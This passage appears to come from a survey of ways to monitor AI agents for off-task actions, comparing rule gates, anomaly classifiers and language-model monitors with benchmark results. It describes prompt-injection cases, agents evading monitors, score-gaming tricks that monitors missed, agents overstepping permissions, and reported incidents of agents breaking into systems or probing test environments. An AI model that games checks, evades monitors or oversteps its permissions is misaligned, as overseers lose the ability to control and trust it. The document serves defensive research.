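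Rules can then follow the links backwards. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction. The agent reads the document, then a sensitive internal file, then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE blocks the email because a rule forbids external messages that depend on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The rule would allow an email that depended only on the vendor's document.

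In a small test of this kind of leak, an agent with only a warning in its prompt sent out the secret data in all five trials, and agents under FORGE did so in none. A second test used a team of agents that looks up drug safety information. The rule required each agent session to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database, and approval from an earlier session didn't count. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They reached the correct conclusion in every trial under both conditions.

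FORGE also raised average success on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% across three frontier models, although one did slightly worse. Reddy and colleagues found a similar benefit with weaker models, so gates from two teams have now shown the effect, but on the same 50 airline tasks. The retail gain was much smaller, from 86.3% to 87.4%.

These gates all work best when each tool does one clear thing. A coding agent often has a single tool that runs any shell command, and a call such as `python tidy.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Running the script would reveal this, but by then it might have done damage.

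Tether avoids the problem by running each command in a disposable layer over the real file system. It records the command's system calls and holds back its network traffic. It then translates these records into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against label rules like the one for `servers.csv`. If the actions pass, Tether applies the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

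Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 bad runs in scope and 74 of 1,590 legitimate ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode with its default rules caught 91.6% of the bad ones and had a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

This is a strong result, but the conditions favoured Tether. "In scope" meant that Tether could trace and interpret every action. This excluded runs with background processes or database queries, and attacks visible only in a file's content. Tether can block background processes and database connections, but it can't yet follow data through them. The team also refined the policy by repeatedly trying it on benchmark runs, so the rates on unfamiliar work are probably worse.

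However, the false-alarm rate may slightly overstate Tether's errors. In 57 of the 74 cases, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside site when the task didn't call for it. Some of those actions were side effects of installing software, but others may well count as off-task.

### The price of memory

Policies that take account of earlier actions are long and hard to write. LeanGuard's three customer-service policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of code, and they cover only the parts of the written policies that a tool-call gate can enforce. Tether's policy has 24 rules plus many lists of exceptions.

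Rules that refer to earlier actions can also be harder to check. Cedar, the older AWS language that Dogwood extends, judges one request at a time, and software can automatically analyse a set of Cedar rules before anyone uses them. That analysis isn't available in Dogwood for rules that refer to earlier actions. Such rules can still be checked, though. Sistla and colleagues proved seven general guarantees about their policy, including that secret data never leaves the machine and its local network. Their proofs assume that Tether has correctly identified what each command did.

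The record of the run also has to be accurate, which is harder when calls run at the same time. InfoQ describes a rule that caps an agent's transfers at $5,000, and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. Adding up requested transfers instead would block the third. The refund rule for action C has the same weakness if its counter goes up only when a refund has finished.

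LeanGuard keeps an agent from repeating a one-time action by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the tool returns no result, the reservation stays in place and blocks another attempt. The drawback is that a customer will occasionally wait for money that a harmless retry would have sent.

Gaps in the record are just as serious. Early versions of Tether missed some of the ways data can move between files, and an agent instructed to evade the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts. After three rounds of fixes, it succeeded in none. FORGE's guarantees do not cover channels that its engineers have not connected to it.

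The most persistent problem is that labels spread. A monitor can't tell exactly which data influenced which, so it has to treat any possible influence as real. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as derived from the first, even if the script copied nothing. A search through every file on the machine also counts as reading the secret ones, which caused the other 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Data pipelines can set off the same kind of rule because their purpose is to read from one place and write to another.

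The language model makes the spread much worse, because anything it writes might depend on anything in its prompt. Once an agent has read a single untrusted web page, a cautious rule has to treat all of its later actions as suspect. Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using an agent whose harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
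|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Labels on everything the agent has read | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules on the origin of each action and argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The last policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, so an agent that has read something untrusted can still do what the user requested. It recovers more than half of the lost tasks with almost the same protection, but the agent still completes about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it does without any policy.

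## The case for conventional classifiers

To write a rule gate, someone has to work out in advance what each task requires. That is manageable for a refund ticket with four tools, but policies that take account of earlier actions already run to hundreds of lines. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that hand-written rules take a great deal of effort and still leave gaps.

Supporters of conventional classifiers propose learning from past runs instead, because nobody can list every off-task action but normal work is repetitive. The support agent, for example, repeatedly looks up an order, refunds it and emails the buyer. A small model can learn that pattern from the logs and score how far each new run departs from it, usually in milliseconds and at very little cost.

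### Learning what is normal

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Denning proposed that people who break into a computer or abuse an account will use the system abnormally, so software can find security violations by comparing activity with a statistical profile of past activity. This approach became known as anomaly detection. One of Denning's examples was an insider leaking documents, who might log in at unusual times or send data to a printer they did not normally use.

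Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied it to programs instead of people. They recorded the system calls that a program made during normal use, then noted which calls came one, two or three places after which others. Their small worked example has a normal trace and a new one:

```
normal   open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
new      open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
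```

The traces differ only in the fourth call, but that call belongs to several pairs. The new trace has 18 pairs of calls up to three places apart, and four of them do not occur in the normal trace, so the mismatch rate is 22%. For example, `open` never comes two places after `read` in the normal trace.

The method worked because programs behave very regularly. Forrest and colleagues put the mail program `sendmail` through 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database of normal pairs. They attributed this regularity to a program's code being mostly static and making its system calls at fixed places. Successful break-ins produced mismatch rates of 0.3% to 5.3%.

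An AI agent is more like a person at a keyboard than a program with fixed code, because the model chooses each call as it goes. In *Computer Intrusion*, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) built profiles of 50 Unix users from 5,000 commands each, then inserted stretches of commands from 20 other users into the later data. They tested whether six statistical methods could detect the blocks of 100 commands that came from someone else. The methods missed between 31% and 66% of these blocks, with false-alarm rates of 1.4% to 6.7%.

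The test was deliberately hard, which helps explain why those results look poor. The impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary things, and the data contained only command names because the researchers left out the arguments for privacy. One impostor kept repeating `sed`, `ln` and `sh`. The account's owner had used all three commands before, but never in that order. Methods based on transitions between commands gave this stretch a high score, while a method based on rare commands did not.

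### Building a classifier from past runs

To build a classifier for the support agent, engineers first collect old runs, with the name, arguments, result and time of every tool call. They set some runs aside for choosing a threshold and others for a final test. If people have labelled enough runs as good or bad, a classifier can learn the difference. But a shop probably has thousands of ordinary runs and very few known bad ones, so it may have to train the classifier on the ordinary runs alone and treat large departures from them as suspicious.

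Next, the engineers choose features. Tool names, their order, the time between calls and refund amounts are easy to turn into numbers, but text needs an extra step. A sentence encoder, a small neural network, turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The encoder does not classify the text, so a detector that uses one can still be a conventional classifier.

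After training, the last step is to choose the score above which a run triggers an alarm. For the rare-command method, Schonlau and colleagues scored held-out training data and set the threshold so that 99% of the scores fell below it, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The rate on later data was 1.4%. Three other methods with the same target had rates between 3.2% and 6.7%, so a threshold set on old data can produce several times as many false alarms as intended on new data.

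Engineers can also use a hard-coded task boundary as a feature in the classifier. The rules for order 4812 then produce a number for each run, such as how many calls named a different order, and the classifier combines this number with the other features. A call outside the boundary no longer triggers a block on its own, which is useful when the engineers only partly trust the boundary they wrote.

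Alternatively, engineers can use the rules to label the training data. They replay old runs through the rules, mark every run that broke one as off-task, and train a classifier on the result. This produces thousands of labelled examples without anyone reading the logs, and the classifier may detect similar behaviour that the rules narrowly miss. But it will also learn the rules' mistakes. For example, a classifier trained on the decisions of Reddy and colleagues' faulty baggage gate would learn to flag legitimate baggage changes.

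### Scoring a run by hand

The simplest useful model of a run is a table of how often each tool follows each other tool. Suppose the shop's old runs give these frequencies, with a small minimum value for transitions that never occurred:

| Previous step | `read_order` | `issue_refund` | `send_email` | `export_customers` | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of run | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
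| `read_order` | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| `issue_refund` | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| `send_email` | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| `export_customers` | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A run's score is its average negative log-probability:

```
score = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pn) / n
```

Here *p1* to *pn* are the table's values for the run's *n* transitions. The rarer a transition is, the more it adds to the score.

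In an ordinary run, the agent reads the order, refunds it, emails the buyer and stops. The probabilities of these four steps are 0.90, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.80. Their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.22, which average 0.28.

In an odd run, the agent reads the order, exports the customer list (action A), sends an email and stops. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.01, 0.40 and 0.80, and their negative logarithms are 0.11, 4.61, 0.92 and 0.22. The average is 1.46, mostly because of the step from `read_order` to `export_customers`. If 99% of the shop's held-back runs score below 1.0, this run triggers an alarm, even though nobody has written a rule about exports.

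The other three actions are harder to catch. If the agent emails the buyer after the first refund, then refunds the order again and sends another email (action C), the run scores 0.70, which is higher than usual but below the threshold. Refunding the wrong order (action B) and pressing the customer to drop a complaint (action D) don't change the sequence of tools, so these runs score 0.28, the same as the ordinary run.

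Averaging also weakens the signal in long runs. If a run had 40 transitions and was ordinary apart from one export, its score would be only about 0.4. The shop could avoid this by scoring a short window of steps at a time or by using the least likely transition instead of the average, but either choice would make harmless oddities more likely to trigger an alarm.

### Detectors that learn from normal runs

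Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, ran into the same averaging problem with embeddings. The first version of the detector averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and passed the result to standard outlier detectors. One of these was an isolation forest, a tree ensemble that gives a high score to cases that a few random splits can separate from the rest. None of the standard detectors had an F1 above 0.69. (F1 combines precision and detection rate in one number between 0 and 1, and is high only if both are high.)

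Advani's final model, Trajectory Guard, processes the steps in order. It is a recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that takes in one step at a time, compresses the whole run into 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original steps from them. Because it has trained only on normal runs, it should rebuild a strange sequence badly. A second part of the network turns the description of the task into another 128 numbers, so that the model can compare a run with the task it is supposed to serve. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

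```
L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction
L_contrastive = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)
```

The function *d* is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The contrastive loss is zero only when a task is closer to its own run than to another task's run by a margin of at least 1. The reconstruction loss is the average squared error in the rebuilt steps. An orderly run that belongs to a different ticket should therefore rebuild well but be far from the assigned task. F1 on a validation set was 0.82 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone and 0.92 with both.

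A later comparison in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) mistakenly lists Trajectory Guard as rule-based. Trajectory Guard's weights come from training on 5,752 normal runs, and it has no hand-written rules.

On a mixed test set, Advani compared the model with an isolation forest and with four language models acting as judges:

| Detector | F1 | Time per run |
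|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.95 | 603 ms |

The advantage in speed is clear. The accuracy comparison is less informative, since the language models are small or old by late 2026 standards. The anomalies are also artificial. Advani had GPT-5 add one to three out-of-place steps to normal runs. In one example, an agent handling roaming charges and a phone upgrade for a telecoms customer also searches for new apps to download. An overeager agent's extra steps would usually be much more closely related to the task.

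Advani also tried the model on failures that GPT-5 had not written. It flagged 86% of the attacked runs in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark for agents that use tools, and 92% of the runs in Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems that failed. However, neither test set contained normal runs, so Advani could not measure false alarms on them, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

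Detection also gets worse on longer runs. F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, and coding agents typically take more than 11 steps. The same 128 numbers have to represent a longer sequence, so valid long runs were harder to rebuild and caused more false alarms.

TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues' system, learns a separate template for each kind of work. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. In its normal runs, the agent first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then gets a recommendation, then collects checklists from one or more of 18 departments in any order. TraceAegis infers these three stages from the logs and cuts each run into short units, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics". It flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in a normal run.

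If the order is familiar, a second check examines the content, for example whether the patient's symptoms fit the department. A language model writes the conditions for this check from past runs and compares new runs with them, so TraceAegis is only partly a conventional detector.

In a second test, with an agent that handles purchase requests, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar sequence of steps, with each of the five language models it used. When the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, it caught between 64 and 130 of 150 runs, depending on the model. Checking runs against the learned order therefore worked well by itself, and most of the remaining difficulty was in judging meaning.

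The best overall result was an F1 of 0.965 on the clinic agent, compared with 0.850 for the same language model judging runs without a template. The published figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of normal runs in that test. Liu and colleagues also tried it at a technology company, where testers disturbed the workflow of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for that trial.

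All three agents followed a nearly fixed workflow, which is where a template works best. The support agent would fit this description well, but a general coding agent would not, because it often takes a legitimate sequence of steps that nobody has recorded.

### Tool names or their contents

The hand-scored runs suggest that a classifier needs more than the names of tools. Zavrak tested this on RAS-Eval by comparing two sets of features, using 605 normal runs and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output or both. The first set contained only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a code number computed from its arguments. The second contained embeddings of the arguments and the response.

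Choosing the right features mattered far more than choosing a sophisticated model. With metadata alone, a neural network that treated each run as a graph of linked calls had an AUROC of 0.64, not far above guessing. With content, every neural network tested reached at least 0.89. The most accurate models were two simpler tree ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.974. Zavrak trained them on the average of the embeddings across each run and the maximum of each numeric feature. Logistic regression reached 0.917, the same as the best neural network.

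These figures come from task-disjoint testing, in which no task appears in both the training and test data. Researchers usually divide runs at random instead, so the model trains on some runs of a task and is tested on others. A classifier can then score well by learning which tools go with which task, without learning anything general about attacks. When Zavrak divided the runs at random, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.898 for metadata and from 0.891 to 0.992 for content. Any result from a random split could be inflated in the same way, and a company whose agent keeps getting new kinds of request should expect performance closer to the lower figures.

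Even the 0.975 may be too high. All the attacked runs came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the normal runs came from eight, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model produced a run, but that check did not cover content, which the high scores depend on. The dataset has too few normal runs from glm-4-flash to settle the question.

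Most of the attacks were also relatively easy to detect. In 82% of them, the attacker had changed both the arguments and the tool's response. The neural network whose results Zavrak broke down by type of attack detected 87% of these, but only 37% (21 of 57) of the attacks that changed the arguments alone. Altering a file path or order number makes little difference to an embedding, so this method misses cases like refunding the wrong order (action B). A rule that compares the order number with the ticket always catches this error.

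ATBench is a set of about 1,000 curated runs with subtler attacks and usually only two or three calls. AUROC on this set was between 0.73 and 0.78. The best of the four simple classifiers detected 61% of unsafe runs but also flagged 21% of safe ones, which is too many for most uses if off-task runs are rare.

Zavrak's classifiers work only on finished runs, and they need labelled attacks for training. They may not need many, though. One of the neural networks still had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAS-Eval when trained with a tenth of the labels, compared with 0.944 with all of them.

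### Reading the agent's own model

A classifier can also use a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Are you still on track!?*, built such a detector, TaskTracker. It records the activations after the model has processed the user's request, and again after the model has also processed a retrieved document. It subtracts the first from the second and passes the difference to a logistic regression, which estimates whether the document contained an instruction of its own.

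In the best layers of the models tested, the AUROC was 0.99 or higher, even for kinds of planted instruction absent from the training data. The AUROC depended on the layer, and for Mistral 7B it rose from 0.701 at the first layer tested to 0.999 at the last.

TaskTracker is a borderline case. Its classifier is conventional and generates no text, but its features come from inside a language model with billions of parameters. Most companies that rent a closed model from a supplier do not have the access this requires. *TrajAD* (2026) fine-tunes a language model with 4 billion parameters to find anomalies in runs, so it differs from a typical language-model monitor only in being trained for the task.

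TaskTracker's training labels record whether a document contained a planted instruction, not whether the model obeyed it, so it detects something narrower than off-task behaviour. An overeager agent that deletes a backup while tidying a folder has received no such instruction, so TaskTracker may have nothing to detect.

Later work has tackled the first of these problems. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a method called BASIS that separates inputs the model would resist from those that would take it over. Other linear classifiers have predicted exposure to planted instructions with an AUROC above 0.90 across eight models. But *DriftNet* also cites a study in which near-perfect scores could come from incidental differences between the clean and the poisoned text. DriftNet's own method uses only the log of the run, not activations, so it also works with closed models.

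### Unusual is not the same as wrong

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detection on live networks after two decades of research. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples and much worse at recognising things that don't belong. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, so it has to treat anything unfamiliar as a potential threat. Real networks constantly produce new but harmless activity, and any of it can set off a false alarm.

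The same problem can arise with the support agent. If the shop's owner asks it to look up an order, export the customer list for a newsletter and email a confirmation, the run scores 1.46, the same as the unauthorised export. If a customer is owed two partial refunds for two broken cups, the agent calls the same sequence of tools as in action C.

Forrest and colleagues had already found a related case in 1996. They set up two email accounts that forwarded messages to each other in a loop, an error that can slow machines down but is not an attack. With sequences of six calls, the loop produced a mismatch rate of 1.8%, six times the rate of one of the successful break-ins, so any threshold low enough to catch that break-in would also have flagged the loop.

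The newer results mostly support the objection. Zavrak's high scores come from classifiers trained on labelled attacks, much as a spam filter is trained on labelled email. First training a neural network on normal runs gave no consistent advantage over using the labels from the start. An earlier detector that Zavrak cites was trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity and had a false-alarm rate of 66.7% on benign data. TraceAegis's success on fixed workflows fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep a detector's scope narrow, since fixed workflows have less harmless variety to trigger false alarms.

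Trajectory Guard is the best counterexample, because it learned its weights from normal runs alone and still had an F1 of 0.92. But GPT-5 generated both the anomalies Advani used to choose the alarm threshold and those used to measure the F1. A team that has not yet had a real incident could not tune its threshold on anomalies so similar to the ones it must detect. Trajectory Guard's precision and detection rate also imply that it flagged roughly one normal run in twenty.

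Wrong behaviour can also be common. A detector trained without labels on Qu and colleagues' runs, in which Claude Code regularly overstepped unless the prompt stated its limits, would treat overstepping as normal. Schonlau and colleagues found a similar problem with their rare-command method, which performed much worse if even a few of an impostor's unusual commands got into the training data. Checking old logs against a task boundary and discarding the runs that break it would remove some of the contamination, but only the kind that the boundary can detect.

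Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that an alarm does not explain what the unusual behaviour means. A score of 1.46 shows that a run is rare, and with a little work an analyst can find which step made it rare. But someone still has to read the request to find out whether the owner asked for the export.

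## The case for monitors built on language models

A language-model monitor can read the request and check whether the shop's owner asked for the export.

Supporters of these monitors argue that whether an action is off-task depends on the meaning of the task. The same tool call can be right for one request and wrong for another, so a detector has to interpret both the request and the action. On this view, rules and small classifiers measure things that often accompany off-task behaviour, such as an unfamiliar recipient or an odd sequence of tools. They fail when these signs appear during on-task work or when off-task behaviour occurs without them.

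### An email that breaks no rule

Action D is the clearest example. Suppose the agent has refunded order 4812 and is about to send the buyer one of these emails:

- "We have refunded your $30. We're sorry the vase arrived broken."
- "We have refunded your $30. That settles the matter, so please withdraw your complaint today."

Both emails go to the right address after a single refund of the right amount. The gate's rule for `send_email` and the permitted sequence of tools allow both, and the table of transitions gives both runs a score of 0.28.

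A rule could block any email that contains the word "complaint", but it would also block "you can still make a complaint" and let through "we hope you'll now let this go". If the customer had asked how to withdraw a complaint, an email much like the second one would be the right reply.

Anthropic describes a real case with the same structure. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode, the permission system in Claude Code, blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. In another incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete whichever job had the most similar name. Both agents used a suitable tool for a related purpose, and only comparing the action with the request reveals the error.

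### How a monitor reaches a verdict

Engineers write a prompt that combines the evidence with a question. For action D, it might contain:

```
task        Resolve the ticket about order 4812.
earlier     read_order 4812
            issue_refund 4812, $30
proposed    send_email to the buyer, with the full text
question    Did the user authorise this action?
answer      A score from 0 (clearly yes) to 1 (clearly no),
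            and a short reason
```

The model might answer 0.9 and explain that the ticket called for a refund, not for pressuring the customer. Ordinary code then blocks the call or raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5. The score is a rating that the model writes, so 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the email is off-task. Some monitors give only a yes or no.

Monitors differ a lot in the evidence they receive. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the monitor for its coding agent receives the planned action and recent context. Auto mode's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Other monitors also receive the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts.

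Anthropic tested the monitor with several combinations of inputs. When the monitor also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of its work influenced the verdict. With tool calls alone, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. That result is good evidence for the main argument, since the monitor could not recognise legitimate work without seeing the user's request.

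### Task Shield

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether each step serves the user's goal instead of whether it is harmful. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer includes a command to give instructions and costs for every dish. Obeying the footer looks harmless, so a monitor that checks for harm would probably allow it, even though the user didn't ask for it.

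Task Shield first uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's messages, which gives a list of goals. It does the same for the agent's messages, the proposed tool calls and the tool results. The model then rates how much each of these instructions contributes to each goal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (directly), and ordinary code adds up the ratings:

```
S(e) = s(e, t1) + s(e, t2) + ... + s(e, tn)
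misaligned if S(e) = 0
```

Here *e* is the instruction and *t1* to *tn* are the user's goals. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's appointments. The call that fetches the calendar scores 0.9 and goes ahead. If a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger, that instruction scores 0, so Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. If the agent still proposes the email, Task Shield blocks the call.

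Jia and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the monitor. Against the strongest of three kinds of planted instruction, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 6.8% | 56.3% |
| A classifier for planted instructions | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 69.8% |

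This was a strong result for 2025, although the experiments ran each task only once and covered only OpenAI's models. Progent's rules cut attacks on the same benchmark to a similarly low level, so the result doesn't show that a language model is necessary for this kind of protection. Many AgentDojo attacks require a tool call that the user's task doesn't need, and a good allowlist can block those calls without understanding the task.

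Task Shield's threshold also makes it a poor fit for action D. It flags an instruction only if the instruction contributes nothing to any goal, and an email to the buyer about the refund surely contributes something. The same is true when a coding agent deletes a backup while tidying a folder. Auto mode's prompt sets a stricter test: the user must have authorised the action, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

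### Cheating and honest failure

A monitor that understands the task should also be able to tell an agent that cheats from one that tries and fails. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test in which the two look alike. The agent has to match a set of orders with their delivery records. Its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The two known ways to cheat are to take unfinished orders off the list and to mark orders complete without citing their delivery records.

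Suppose two agents each have six orders to process. One works through all six, makes mistakes in three and marks them all complete. The other does three correctly and deletes the rest from its list. Both get a visible score of 100%, although each completed only three orders correctly. To label the runs, Kezendirane replayed each one and undid the suspected manipulation. Restoring the deleted orders cuts the second agent's score to 50%. The first agent's score stays at 100% because its errors were honest mistakes and there is no manipulation to undo.

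An agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced 60 runs, including 14 with an attempt to cheat and 35 honest failures. Two language models judged the runs under two prompts. The narrow prompt defined manipulation as only the two known tricks, and the broad one as any action that raised the score without real progress. For comparison, Kezendirane also wrote one fixed rule to detect each trick.

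| Monitor | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad prompt | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, narrow prompt | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

(The AUROC compares attempts to cheat only with honest failures whose visible score was too high.)

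Depending on the prompt, the smaller model, Llama, either missed most of the cheating or flagged most of the honest failures. Gemini separated the two much better. It could also do the underlying task in nine of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Llama. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 14 positive cases, and the 95% interval for Gemini's score of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The models also differ in ways other than capability, so capability may not account for all of the gain.

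The two rules beat both models, but they encode the same two definitions that Kezendirane used to label the runs, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. The value of a language model should lie in catching tricks that nobody has written down, and Kezendirane also tested a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned. An agent that has finished two of four orders can add two unrelated orders to its list and complete those, which raises its score from 50% to 67%.

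Gemini, the more capable monitor, flagged none of 25 scripted runs with this trick, even under the broad prompt. It usually described the extra orders correctly but classed the run as an incomplete task, so it identified what the agent did without working out how that affected the score. Llama, given the full log and the narrow prompt, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but every explanation wrongly described the agent as removing orders. The rules flagged nothing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a light model and ran with minimal reasoning, so a frontier model might well do better, but nobody has tried one on this test.

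### Misses against false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on a much larger set of 3,010 responses. Half contain misbehaviour, and each has a well-behaved counterpart for the same request. The misbehaviour includes breaking safety rules or permissions, giving a wrong answer because the user suggested it, and exploiting a loophole in how the work is evaluated.

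Across the 22 models, the miss rate (one minus the detection rate) ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less usually raised more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54), and the wording of the prompt shifted the balance:

| Monitor | Missed, yes-or-no prompt | False alarms, yes-or-no prompt | Missed, must quote evidence | False alarms, must quote evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
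| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |

Asking for evidence made three of these four models find fault with far more good work, although it was meant to make the monitors more careful.

Training helped only with familiar misbehaviour. After Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on insecure code, it went from missing 59% of that kind of code to missing none, but it still missed 86% of the loophole cases in coding tasks. Conventional classifiers have a similar weakness with unfamiliar attacks.

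These false-alarm rates are much higher than the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, but the tests are very different. Yang and colleagues paired every bad response with a good one to the same request, and used older, cheaper models. They also tested answers, code and reasoning, with few of the tool calls that an agent monitor would check. Anthropic measured false alarms on its staff's everyday tool calls, most of which are obviously fine.

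### Monitors in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A person has to approve any action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that makes this decision instead. It considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

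In a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic cases with planted instructions.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Auto-review was not running, but according to OpenAI's technical report, in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are retrospective, and OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring.

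Anthropic also had incidents that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies, in real time, when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. "Classifier" could mean a language model, as it does in auto mode, or something smaller. For outside evaluators, Anthropic recommends either a model or a set of rules, as long as the monitor is told the scope of the exercise, so it evidently doesn't think every boundary needs a language model to enforce it.

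Auto mode has more published error rates than the other monitors. It missed 17% of real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. After Anthropic strengthened it in response to attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code, but real users approve 97% of permission prompts.

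besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on harder cases, where authorised and unauthorised targets sat side by side. Auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 actions that overstepped, and it blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Its fixed rules let some actions skip the language model, but auto mode still missed 70% of the overstepping actions in the category that the model reviews. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest that a monitor can struggle with the cases that are supposed to justify using one.

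### Objections and replies

The most common security objection is that a monitor reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their testers found ways to mislead auto-review. One response is to limit what the monitor reads, as auto mode does by removing the agent's messages and the tool results. However, the monitor then can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or invented it. This matters little for action D, because the wording of the email is an argument of the tool call, which the monitor can still read.

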